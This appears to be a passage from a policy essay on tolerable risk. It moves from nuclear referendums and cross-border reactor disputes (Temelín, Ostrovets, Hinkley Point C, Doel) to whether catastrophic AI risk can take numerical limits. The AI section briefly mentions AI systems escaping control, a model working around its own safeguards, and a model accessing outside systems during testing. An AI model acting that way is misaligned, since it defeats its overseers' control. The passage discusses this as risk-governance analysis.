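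Critics of referendums have plenty of evidence that voters respond to recent accidents, party loyalty and the wording of the ballot, but members of parliament respond to the same things. Sweden's parliament reversed its policy by a margin of two votes, and Italy's politicians have changed direction on nuclear power as often as its voters. Unlike voters in a referendum, members of parliament can hear experts, amend a proposal and correct a mistake the following year. A referendum usually offers a yes or a no, sometimes on a question that a party chose for its own advantage.

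Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, made a narrower objection after the 2025 vote. He said that nuclear safety requires scientific verification and that a single referendum cannot fully resolve it. He was right that a vote can't establish whether Maanshan's pumps will work in an earthquake. But deciding what chance of failure people should accept takes more than science, and Lai himself said that safety was also a matter of "public peace of mind".

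A ballot could include a limit on the chance of an accident, such as the one Commissioner Bernthal proposed in 1986: no more than one accident with substantial off-site damage in 1,000 years across the whole country. Voters could choose between that limit, a stricter one and no nuclear power, with an estimate of what each would cost. Many would find it hard to judge the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the calculations would be as uncertain as before. But the regulator would have a level of risk that the public had chosen, and would have to show that each new plant was consistent with it.

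## Neighbouring countries and reactor licensing

A reactor license has legal force only in the country that issues it, but an accident can contaminate others. On April 28, 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and its managers first suspected their own reactor. The radioactive material had come from Chernobyl, about 1,100 kilometers away in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned other countries. Rain deposited caesium-137 across Scandinavia, Austria and Britain. British officials restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions in 2012. The Soviet Union paid other countries no compensation.

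### What the treaties give a neighbor

Governments agreed within five months of Chernobyl to warn each other promptly about future accidents, but they took longer to agree on how to treat neighbouring countries before an accident.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires a country planning a reactor to consult nearby countries that the reactor is likely to affect, and to give them enough information to judge the danger for themselves. Every three years, each member reports on the safety of its plants and answers questions from the others. The UK government welcomed this peer review in its 2026 report. But the discussions are confidential, and the convention sets no common level of acceptable risk and has no penalties.

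After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent releases that contaminate land for years, and that existing plants move towards that standard. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but no legal force. The European Union had put a comparable objective into a binding directive the year before. It applies in full to plants that got their construction license after August 2014, while older plants need only "reasonably practicable" improvements. Neither the declaration nor the directive gives a frequency for the releases to be avoided.

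The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which governs nuclear energy in the EU, has a narrower rule. Under Article 37, a member state must send the European Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, including discharges from a reactor, so that the Commission can give an opinion on whether the plan might contaminate another member state. The German state of Saarland brought a case over the French plant at Cattenom, and in 1988 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that France had to get the Commission's opinion before authorizing the discharges. The plant's first reactor was already running by then, and France was still free to disregard the opinion.

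The Espoo Convention gives neighbors the most. It took effect on September 10, 1997, and has 45 parties, including the EU itself, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). It applies to a list of large projects, among them nuclear power stations. If such a project is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact", the host country has to:

1. notify the countries that may be affected;
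2. send them an environmental assessment that covers the project's alternatives;
3. let their public comment on the same terms as its own;
4. consult their governments;
5. take due account of all this in the final decision.

A host that has done all five can still approve the reactor over every objection.

Two older sets of treaties, the Paris and Vienna conventions, deal with compensation. The operator has to pay even if it was not at fault, but victims can normally sue only in the country where the accident happened. Countries may cap the total, though some, including Germany, do not. Since 2022 the Paris rules have required the operator to cover at least €700 million, and a supplementary convention brings the total to €1.5 billion with public money. TEPCO has paid over ¥10 trillion for the Fukushima accident, or roughly €60 billion, forty times that total. Austria stayed out of both conventions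 and lets its residents sue at home for unlimited damages, although they might struggle to collect from a foreign company.

### Temelín and the Melk agreement

Temelín is a two-reactor Czech plant about 50 kilometers from Austria, where voters rejected the country's own reactor in 1978. When the power company ČEZ prepared to start Temelín in the autumn of 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings.

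Czechia was then negotiating to join the EU, which required the consent of every member, so Austria could block its entry. In December 2000 the two heads of government met in Melk, Austria, with the EU's commissioner for enlargement. The Czech side agreed to an environmental assessment open to Austrians, a direct line for reporting incidents and a joint expert review of safety. A second agreement in November 2001 listed technical concerns and what the Czechs would do about them. One was that high-pressure steam and water pipes ran close together outside the containment.

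In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition to block Czech membership of the EU unless Temelín closed. The Austrian government did not use its veto, and Czechia joined in 2004 with both reactors running.

The state of Upper Austria, which owned farmland 60 kilometers from the plant, also sued ČEZ in an Austrian court. Austrian law let landowners seek an order to stop a nuisance from neighbouring land, but not if the Austrian authorities had licensed its source. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not protect its own licensed plants from such orders while denying that protection to a plant licensed in another member state. The Czech license therefore protected ČEZ in Austria too, even though no Austrian authority had had a say in it.

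The Melk agreement contained more technical commitments than any nuclear treaty required at the time, but Austria got them through its power over its neighbour's entry to the EU. A country can use that leverage only once, and only against a neighbour that wants to join.

### Ostrovets

Lithuania had no such leverage over Belarus, which began building two Russian-designed reactors at Ostrovets in 2013. According to a Lithuanian note in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018), the plant is 40 kilometers from Vilnius, the capital, and a severe accident could affect up to a third of Lithuania's population.

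Lithuania complained under the Espoo Convention, and the parties ruled against Belarus four times:

| Date | Decision | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Belarus broke the convention when it began construction | Under construction |
| February 2019 | Belarus did not justify its choice of site | Nearly complete |
| December 2020 | Breach reaffirmed | First reactor connected to the grid |
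| December 2023 | Breach reaffirmed | Both reactors running |

The 2014 decision also asked Belarus to get an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). Belarus invited the agency's site experts three years later. By Lithuania's account, it excluded population density, earthquakes, geology and the environmental assessment from their review, the subjects most relevant to whether a reactor should be 40 kilometers from a capital. In 2018, a separate EU-led review of the plant's ability to withstand extreme events found serious deficiencies.

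The parties usually decide by consensus, but they put the 2019 ruling to a vote, and it passed with a three-quarters majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019), they recalled that their decisions bind every party. The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention contains no test of "sufficient" information and that nobody had explained what was missing. The complaint has some merit, since a party should know what it has to prove. But the convention requires the host to describe reasonable alternatives, including other locations, and Lithuania says in its note that Belarus chose the site before the cross-border assessment was finished.

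The four decisions concerned the evidence and the procedure, and none found that the site was unsafe. The convention gives nobody the power to stop construction. *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*, from the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the 2020 decision as support for Lithuania's efforts to make the plant's operation safer, a more modest aim than preventing the plant from operating.

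Lithuania also refused to buy the plant's electricity. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) reports that officials cited the Espoo ruling as justification. NucNet reported that EU leaders discussed measures against such imports in 2020. The three Baltic states disconnected their grids from the Russian and Belarusian system in February 2025. Refusing the electricity makes the plant less profitable for Belarus but does not reduce the risk to the people of Vilnius while it runs.

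### Hinkley Point C

Britain approved Hinkley Point C in March 2013 without formally notifying any other country under the Espoo Convention. The minister had concluded that the project was unlikely to have significant effects abroad. An Taisce, the Irish national trust, challenged this in the English courts. The Irish coast is about 240 kilometers from the site, and An Taisce argued that the minister should have considered what a severe accident could do there, however improbable.

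The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in August 2014. It accepted that an effect can be "likely" if there is a real risk of it, even if it will probably never happen. But it held that the minister could treat a severe accident as too improbable to count, and could rely on the nuclear regulator to keep the probability that low. The judges saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

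In 2016 the committee that monitors the Espoo Convention found that Britain should have notified its neighbours, because a significant impact abroad from a major accident could not be ruled out. In June 2017 the committee for the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation, also found against Britain, in a case about whether the German public should have had a chance to take part. It said authorities have to consider how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

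Britain denied any breach but began writing to other countries. In December 2016 it asked Ireland whether notification would still be useful, according to the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that the Espoo committee wanted Britain to consider stopping work until countries such as Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had answered the same question. Britain kept building, and in July 2017 the UK government (2017) sent Germany a link to the project's environmental summary and invited it to comment. The government pointed out that the Espoo parties had not endorsed the committee's finding at their meeting the month before. The parties had postponed all their compliance decisions because they could not agree. They endorsed the finding in February 2019, by the same majority as in the Ostrovets case and almost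 six years after the minister's approval.

Austria went to court over the project's state aid rather than its safety. In October 2014 the European Commission had approved British aid for Hinkley, including a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years. Austria argued that promoting nuclear power was not in the EU's common interest. The Court of Justice finally dismissed the case in September 2020, holding that the aid did not need to serve a common interest and that each member state may choose its own energy sources.

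The dispute changed what Britain does. It notified Ireland about Sizewell C in July 2020, two years before approving it, and Ireland held a national consultation, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* (2022). Austria also took part, and its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, concluded that it could not assess the danger to Austria because none of the enormous number of documents contained calculations for a severe accident.

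### When is an unlikely accident a "likely" effect?

These disputes over notification are all about what "likely" means. In normal operation, a modern reactor has almost no effect 100 kilometers away, so if the host country may ignore severe accidents because they are improbable, it rarely has to notify other countries.

A station with two reactors that each run for 60 years accumulates 120 reactor-years. If a large release happens once in 10 million reactor-years, the chance of one during the station's life is about 1 in 83,000. At once in a million, the chance is about 1 in 8,300, and at once in 100,000, the American benchmark for a large early release, it is about 1 in 830. In ordinary speech, few people would call even a 1 in 830 chance likely. The chance of a release reaching any particular country is lower still, because the wind would carry only some releases towards it.

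The four main rulings drew the line in different places:

| Body | Case | Does a remote accident trigger consultation abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| English Court of Appeal, 2014 | Hinkley Point C | No, if the minister reasonably finds it too improbable |
| Aarhus committee, 2017 | Hinkley Point C | Yes, its possible size counts even if the risk is very small |
| Espoo parties, 2019 | Hinkley Point C | Yes, unless the host can exclude a significant impact |
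| EU Court of Justice, 2019 | Doel | Yes for reactors near a border, with no probability discussed |

The English reading has the advantage of giving words their usual meaning and limiting which accidents count. If every conceivable accident counted, a country might have to consult most of Europe about each reactor.

But it makes the convention's list hard to explain. Governments put nuclear power stations on the list five years after Chernobyl, and an accident is the main way a power station could harm another country. The international bodies' reading also matches the rule in the Kalkar judgment that the acceptable probability falls as the possible harm grows. And finding an effect "likely" only requires the host to send documents, wait for comments and answer them, and a low threshold is easier to justify for a duty to consult than for a power to prohibit.

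Another problem is that the host country judges whether an accident is too improbable to mention, and it relies largely on estimates from the developer and its own regulator, which are what a neighbor would most want to check. The Umweltbundesamt's *Hinkley Point C* (2013), an expert statement on Britain's assessment, warned against treating calculated accident probabilities as more than very rough indicators. Austria instead used a project that modeled where the fallout from severe accidents would land. The modeling shows how bad an accident could be in Austria, but a neighbor that looks only at consequences will find nearly every reactor in Europe alarming.

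### Doel and the aging reactors

The Court of Justice considered older reactors in its judgment on Doel 1 and 2, two units near Antwerp and the Dutch border. Belgium's phase-out law of 2003 would have closed both in 2015. That year parliament extended their lives by about ten years, with €700 million of modernization, but nobody assessed the environmental effects first. Two Belgian environmental groups sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations Doel* (2019), the court held that:

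- the extension and the works were a single project, with environmental risks on a scale comparable to those of first starting the plant;
- Belgium therefore had to assess the project and consult the Netherlands before passing the law;
- it could do the missing assessment afterwards, as long as this did not become a way around the rules;
- Belgian judges could keep the unlawful extension in force temporarily if closing the reactors posed a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that nothing else could avert.

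In 2020 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law but kept its effects until the end of 2022 so that the government could carry out the assessment. The ruling never forced the reactors to stop, and they closed in 2025 when their ten-year extension ran out. The Dutch were consulted about a decision that had already been in force for years, but the judgment established that parliaments, as well as regulators, must consult neighbouring countries before extending a reactor's life.

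Mraz (2022), in *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension*, counted about 120 reactors in Europe that were more than 30 years old. By April 2022, countries had started cross-border assessments of lifetime extensions for only 20. The Espoo parties adopted guidance on the subject in December 2020, and the Council of the European Union called it the most sensitive item at their meeting.

The latest test is in France, where the nuclear regulator approved the continued operation of Tricastin 1, in the Rhône valley, in June 2023 without a cross-border assessment. In November 2025 the Espoo committee found that this breached the convention, according to *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) by Joint Project, a network of groups critical of nuclear power. The parties are due to vote on the finding in December 2026. If they confirm it, neighbouring countries could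 ask to be consulted about many more French reactors, since France has dozens of a similar age and design.

Austria won its clearest court victory in September 2025, when the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approval of Hungarian state aid for two new reactors at Paks. The Court did so because the Commission had not checked whether Hungary could lawfully give the construction contract to a Russian company without a tender. As in the Hinkley case, Austria considered the reactors dangerous but had to challenge them on financial grounds. Hungary said at the time that it would continue building.

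Small modular reactors will raise the question again. In November 2025 the British government chose Wylfa, on the Welsh coast roughly 100 kilometers from Ireland, as the site for its first ones, which will use a Rolls-Royce design. ČEZ plans to build the same design at Temelín. A smaller core contains less radioactive material, so a host country could argue more convincingly that an accident would not do significant harm abroad. But each site may have several reactors, and Wylfa is less than half as far from Ireland as Hinkley Point is.

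### How much say should a neighbor have?

The case for giving neighbouring countries a stronger voice is that their people bear a risk without the jobs, taxes or cheap electricity that might make it worthwhile, and can't vote out the minister who imposed it. Luxembourg's capital is about 25 kilometres from the French nuclear plant at Cattenom, and a severe accident there could make much of the country uninhabitable. Luxembourg had no legal way to refuse the risk, so in 2016 its prime minister offered France money towards closing the plant, but France declined.

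Governments that build reactors reply that each country should decide its own energy policy, and that a veto would be just as one-sided. Austria would lose nothing if Czechia had no nuclear power, and would presumably veto every reactor it could. Czechia would have to replace the electricity, and in 2000 the alternative was mostly brown coal, whose pollution also crosses borders. Neighbors also have motives other than safety. Lithuania objected to a Russian-built plant in Belarus, but for a quarter of a century it ran two Chernobyl-type reactors of its own a few kilometers from the Belarusian border.

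International courts have sided with the builders on this point. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a pulp mill in Uruguay, on a river the country shares with Argentina. The judges held that general international law requires an environmental assessment when a project may do significant harm across a border. They found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but refused to order the mill's removal.

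Sovereignty is a good argument against giving neighbors a veto, but not against a common limit on risk. Countries could jointly set a limit on how often a reactor may release enough caesium to contaminate land abroad, as Japan's regulator has done for releases at home. Each could still choose its own energy sources, and its neighbors could hold it to the agreed limit. Such an agreement seems a long way off, since governments would not accept even the non-numerical objective in the failed Swiss amendment. Removing the caps on liability may be more achievable, because several countries have already done it. Neighbors would still have no say over the license, but the host country could no longer ignore most of the cost that an accident would impose abroad.

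## Setting a tolerable level of catastrophic AI risk

No government has set a numerical limit on the chance that an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe. The companies that build these systems decide for themselves how much risk to accept. They usually define the limit as a capability that a model must not have without extra safeguards, and seldom as a probability.

The feared catastrophes include terrorists making a biological weapon with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control. Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories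 of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Who sets the level now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they were adequately reduced. Each company could choose its own thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by the safeguards in place.

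Most AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. A typical threshold is the ability to help an untrained person produce a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards before going further. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve company policies of this general type in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all meant to keep risk at an acceptable level.

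Such a threshold determines when a company should add protection, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy at 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the policy only implied one through its capability thresholds. The reviewers wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

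Companies can also rewrite their own safety policies, whereas a nuclear operator can't rewrite the conditions of its license. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Both changes can be defended, because a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one, and rules should change when they prove inadequate.

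The European Union comes closest to outside control. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that sign specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but the Act is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It can therefore challenge a company's criteria, although neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit to compare them with.

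American rules leave the same gap. California's law on advanced AI defines an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Illinois has a law on audits, but while auditors can check whether a company follows its policy, they need someone else's standard to judge whether the policy allows too much risk. In May 2026 OpenAI explained how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and wrote that its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

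In September OpenAI went further and called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Also that month, the company called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

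### Proposals for a numerical limit

In nuclear power, regulators set the quantitative thresholds, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want AI to move in that direction, but gradually. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated amount.
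2. Map the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and require safeguards from that point on.

For now, they would use the limit to inform decisions, but not to determine them, because the risk estimates are so unreliable. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

Copying a limit from another industry is hard because the limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion a year. British officials call such an accident unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year if it involves transporting dangerous substances. Swiss officials use 1 in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations.

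The baseline for measuring risk also matters. If companies count only the risk that their own models add to what competitors' models already cause, each could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that all of them might then behave recklessly. A reactor operator is not allowed to excuse its plant's risk by citing the risk from a neighboring plant.

Some writers borrow the nuclear numbers directly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work). It says that the US requires reactor designs to keep the frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, and proposes that the project's board set its own thresholds. But the NRC uses that figure as a benchmark and has repeatedly declined to make it a limit. A core meltdown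 may also kill nobody, so the figure is a poor guide to how often society would accept a catastrophe.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are taking over a decision that belongs to the public. They contrast this with older safety thresholds, which they say came largely from broad democratic deliberation. Their objection has merit, but they overstate how democratically the older thresholds were set. American and British regulators consulted the public on their nuclear figures, but no legislature voted on them. The nuclear threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, 1 in 10,000 deaths a year, was only a proposal that Chauncey Starr made while working for the industry.

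Other researchers have borrowed the method but not the numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) keeps the practice of tracing how a hazard leads to harm, but does not require precise failure rates. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace each path forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, rate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and write down their assumptions.

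Researchers have not settled on a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no agreement on the state of the art, although the European code requires companies to use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises companies and governments on how to set thresholds but deliberately draws no red lines.

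### What the nuclear figures would allow

If an event would kill everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the event's yearly probability, so a limit on individual risk is also a limit on the event. Britain's limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which allows about a 1 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) that everyone dies within a century. The American objective for prompt death in an accident, 1 in 2 million a year, is 200 times stricter.

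Britain also has a criterion for large accidents, under which a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people is intolerable. It can be extended to larger accidents by assuming that twice as many deaths must be half as likely:

1. Expected deaths at the limit: 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 a year.
2. People who could die: about 8.2 billion.
3. Permitted frequency: 0.01 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 820 billion a year.

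| Borrowed rule | Permitted chance of killing everyone, per year | Per century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 820,000 |
| US objective for prompt death | 1 in 2 million | about 1 in 20,000 | 4,100 |
| British 50-death criterion, extended | about 1 in 820 billion | about 1 in 8 billion | 0.01 |

The two British rules differ by a factor of 82 million because a limit on individual risk doesn't depend on how many people share the risk. For an accident that kills 100 people, both rules set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year. For one that kills 10,000, the extended criterion is 100 times stricter, and the gap grows with the number of deaths. The gap is fairly small near a single plant because an accident there can kill only a limited number of people.

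Neither British answer is satisfactory. The individual limit treats the death of everyone as no worse, for each person, than an industrial accident in one town. It also leaves out everybody who would have been born later. The extended criterion counts every living person, but it sets a frequency too low for anyone to demonstrate. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which is thousands of times more often than the criterion would permit. HSE based the criterion on Canvey Island and never meant it for billions of deaths. Extending it also assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. With the steeper slope of Farmer's line, the permitted frequency would be more than 10,000 times lower still.

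Whoever sets a limit also has to specify what it covers. If five companies each ran at Britain's individual limit, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 5 percent a century. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit should be stricter when it covers only part of the risk. A limit for the whole world would have to be divided among companies, and they would probably fight over their shares.

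*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the remaining years, 3 percent is about 1 in 2,400 a year, four times Britain's individual limit. The paper also lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 percent. Over the same period, that is at most about 1 in 740,000 a year, which is within the British limit but could still exceed the American objective.

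The ALARP duty still applies below Britain's limit, so the limit does not by itself permit a company to run that much risk. Suppose a safeguard halved a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of everyone dying. It would avert 410,000 expected deaths a year, worth £270 billion at the £660,000 per death that HSE cited in 1992. The duty to spend up to that amount, and beyond it, would constrain a company far more than the limit would. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, turn to ALARP for harms so severe that they look infinite. ALARP does direct attention to what a developer can still do to reduce the risk, but if the harm really were infinite, no cost would ever be grossly disproportionate, and someone would still have to decide when to stop spending.

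### What people say they would accept

A survey of 933 Australians suggests that the public would want much less risk than the British limit allows. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year worldwide. Noetel says forecasters' estimates imply a risk at least 4,000 times higher. A risk 4,000 times higher would mean 600,000 deaths a year on average, or about 1 in 14,000 for each person alive. Noetel compares this to five airliners crashing every day, but it would fall within Britain's limit for an individual.

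Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Britain's limit allows roughly the same risk over a century, with no particular benefit in return. Eighty percent of the respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

The answers show a strong preference for caution, but they are a weak basis for an exact limit. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Respondents also lose nothing by favoring a hypothetical delay, though a real one might keep a sick person from getting a treatment. The survey covers only one country, and people in places with more to gain from cheap medical advice or faster growth might answer differently.

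*The Economics of p(doom)* models how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The planner accepts a one-time risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, which is the risk Britain's individual limit allows over 28 years. This threshold depends heavily on how fast AI would make the economy grow and how much extra income is worth to people who are already comfortable. Even though the calculation is designed to give the benefits their full weight, the threshold is well below the 10 to 25 percent risk that several heads of AI companies have mentioned.

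### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear power is a good place to look for precedents because in both fields the worst accidents are too severe to learn about by trial and error, and developers know much more than the officials who oversee them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to AI among the industries it examines, and compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers who draw on reactor safety are generally optimistic that AI regulation can build on it.

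The comparison between nuclear and AI risk is weakest on evidence. Nuclear analysts can check their estimates against about 21,000 reactor-years and three core-melt accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. If the world used advanced AI for ten years without a catastrophe, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly chance of one was below about 26 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

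AI also has no clear equivalent of a reactor-year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an aviation standard of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. For one AI system running all year, or 8,760 hours, the same standard would allow a failure chance of about 1 in 114,000 a year. If a company ran 1,000 copies and counted each separately, the standard would allow about 1 in 114 across all of them. But the copies share the same flaws, and a single catastrophe might involve all of them.

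Estimates of the probability of extinction don't fill the gap, because they are mostly personal judgments. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in a large survey of AI researchers and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thinks knowing what researchers in the field believe is important. Both can be right, because widespread fear among specialists is a reason to investigate but not a measured frequency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out possible pathways and scores them, but warns that the scores cannot be converted into a probability without a separate model and evidence.

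AI systems also change faster than reactors. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, so old failure records remain useful. AI companies replace their models within months and keep giving them new tools. According to Jackson and colleagues, the nuclear method fits general-purpose AI systems poorly because it relies on analysts to identify most failures in advance, while these systems' reasoning is opaque and their errors may be hard to notice.

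The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. Doing the same for AI would ignore one of the main dangers, because terrorists or criminals may deliberately use a model to cause harm. A capable model might also act to get around its own safeguards, which reactor equipment does not do.

Suppose a company uses three safeguards and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if a model that defeats the first has a 50 percent chance of defeating each of the others, all three fail once in 400 attempts. Two pumps that share an electricity supply can also fail together, but a model may actively look for a weakness that the safeguards share.

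A regulator can keep reactors away from cities and plan to evacuate the people who live nearby, but an AI catastrophe could reach everyone, wherever they live. A country has no veto over a reactor license granted by its neighbor. With AI, every country is exposed to risk from the few that host the leading companies, and has no veto over what those few allow.

The benefits of advanced AI are harder to assess than those of a nuclear reactor, whose electricity people could get from other sources at a known price. AI might bring medical discoveries that save many lives. If it saved a million people a year, that would exceed the 820,000 expected deaths at Britain's individual limit, and someone who counted only people alive today might accept the risk. But nobody has shown that AI will save so many, or that less dangerous systems could not deliver much of the same benefit. The figure for expected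 deaths also leaves out future generations. British regulators could rely on ministers to judge whether the country needed a reactor, but no one has that role for the world's use of AI.

### Deciding without a precise probability

Regulation is possible without reliable probabilities. American officials licensed reactors for two decades before anyone could calculate their risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that nuclear regulators still pair risk calculations with the older, deterministic check that a plant can withstand a fixed set of accidents. A similar rule for AI might require a company to show that a model could not leave its test environment even if it tried. The company would not have to estimate how likely the model is to try.

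A wide range of estimates can also be enough for a decision. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and every credible estimate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the risk is too high whichever estimate is right. A range is less useful when it extends to both sides of the limit, and combining several uncertain steps makes it wider. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about five stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. If the estimate for each stage could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 243. If the resulting range included the limit, someone would have to decide whether the uncertainty counts for or against the company.

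Qualitative goals avoid false precision. The American goal that people should bear "no significant additional risk" would make sense for AI, and a legislature could pass it without endorsing a particular forecast. But the NRC added numbers to that goal because officials could interpret "significant" in very different ways. A qualitative goal for AI would have the same weakness unless an outside body interpreted it.

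A safety case can address a hazard that statistics cannot measure, as the CEGB's argument about cracks in the Sizewell B pressure vessel did. An AI company could argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that its safeguards would work even if it had the capability, and that monitoring would catch attempts to get around those safeguards. Objectors could challenge each claim separately, which they can't do with only an estimate of 5 percent.

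This approach is hard to apply to the most advanced systems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges that developers cannot yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than today's. If governments applied OpenAI's proposal literally, some large training runs would have to wait until the science improved. If they accepted weaker arguments to let the runs go ahead, the safety case would become a formality. Either way, governments would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody put a number on it.

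The result also depends on who judges the case. At present a company can write the case, assess it and decide whether to proceed. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt development after crossing a threshold. OpenAI provided some evidence against that in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards. It resumed the run on August 28, after judging for itself that the safeguards were good enough.
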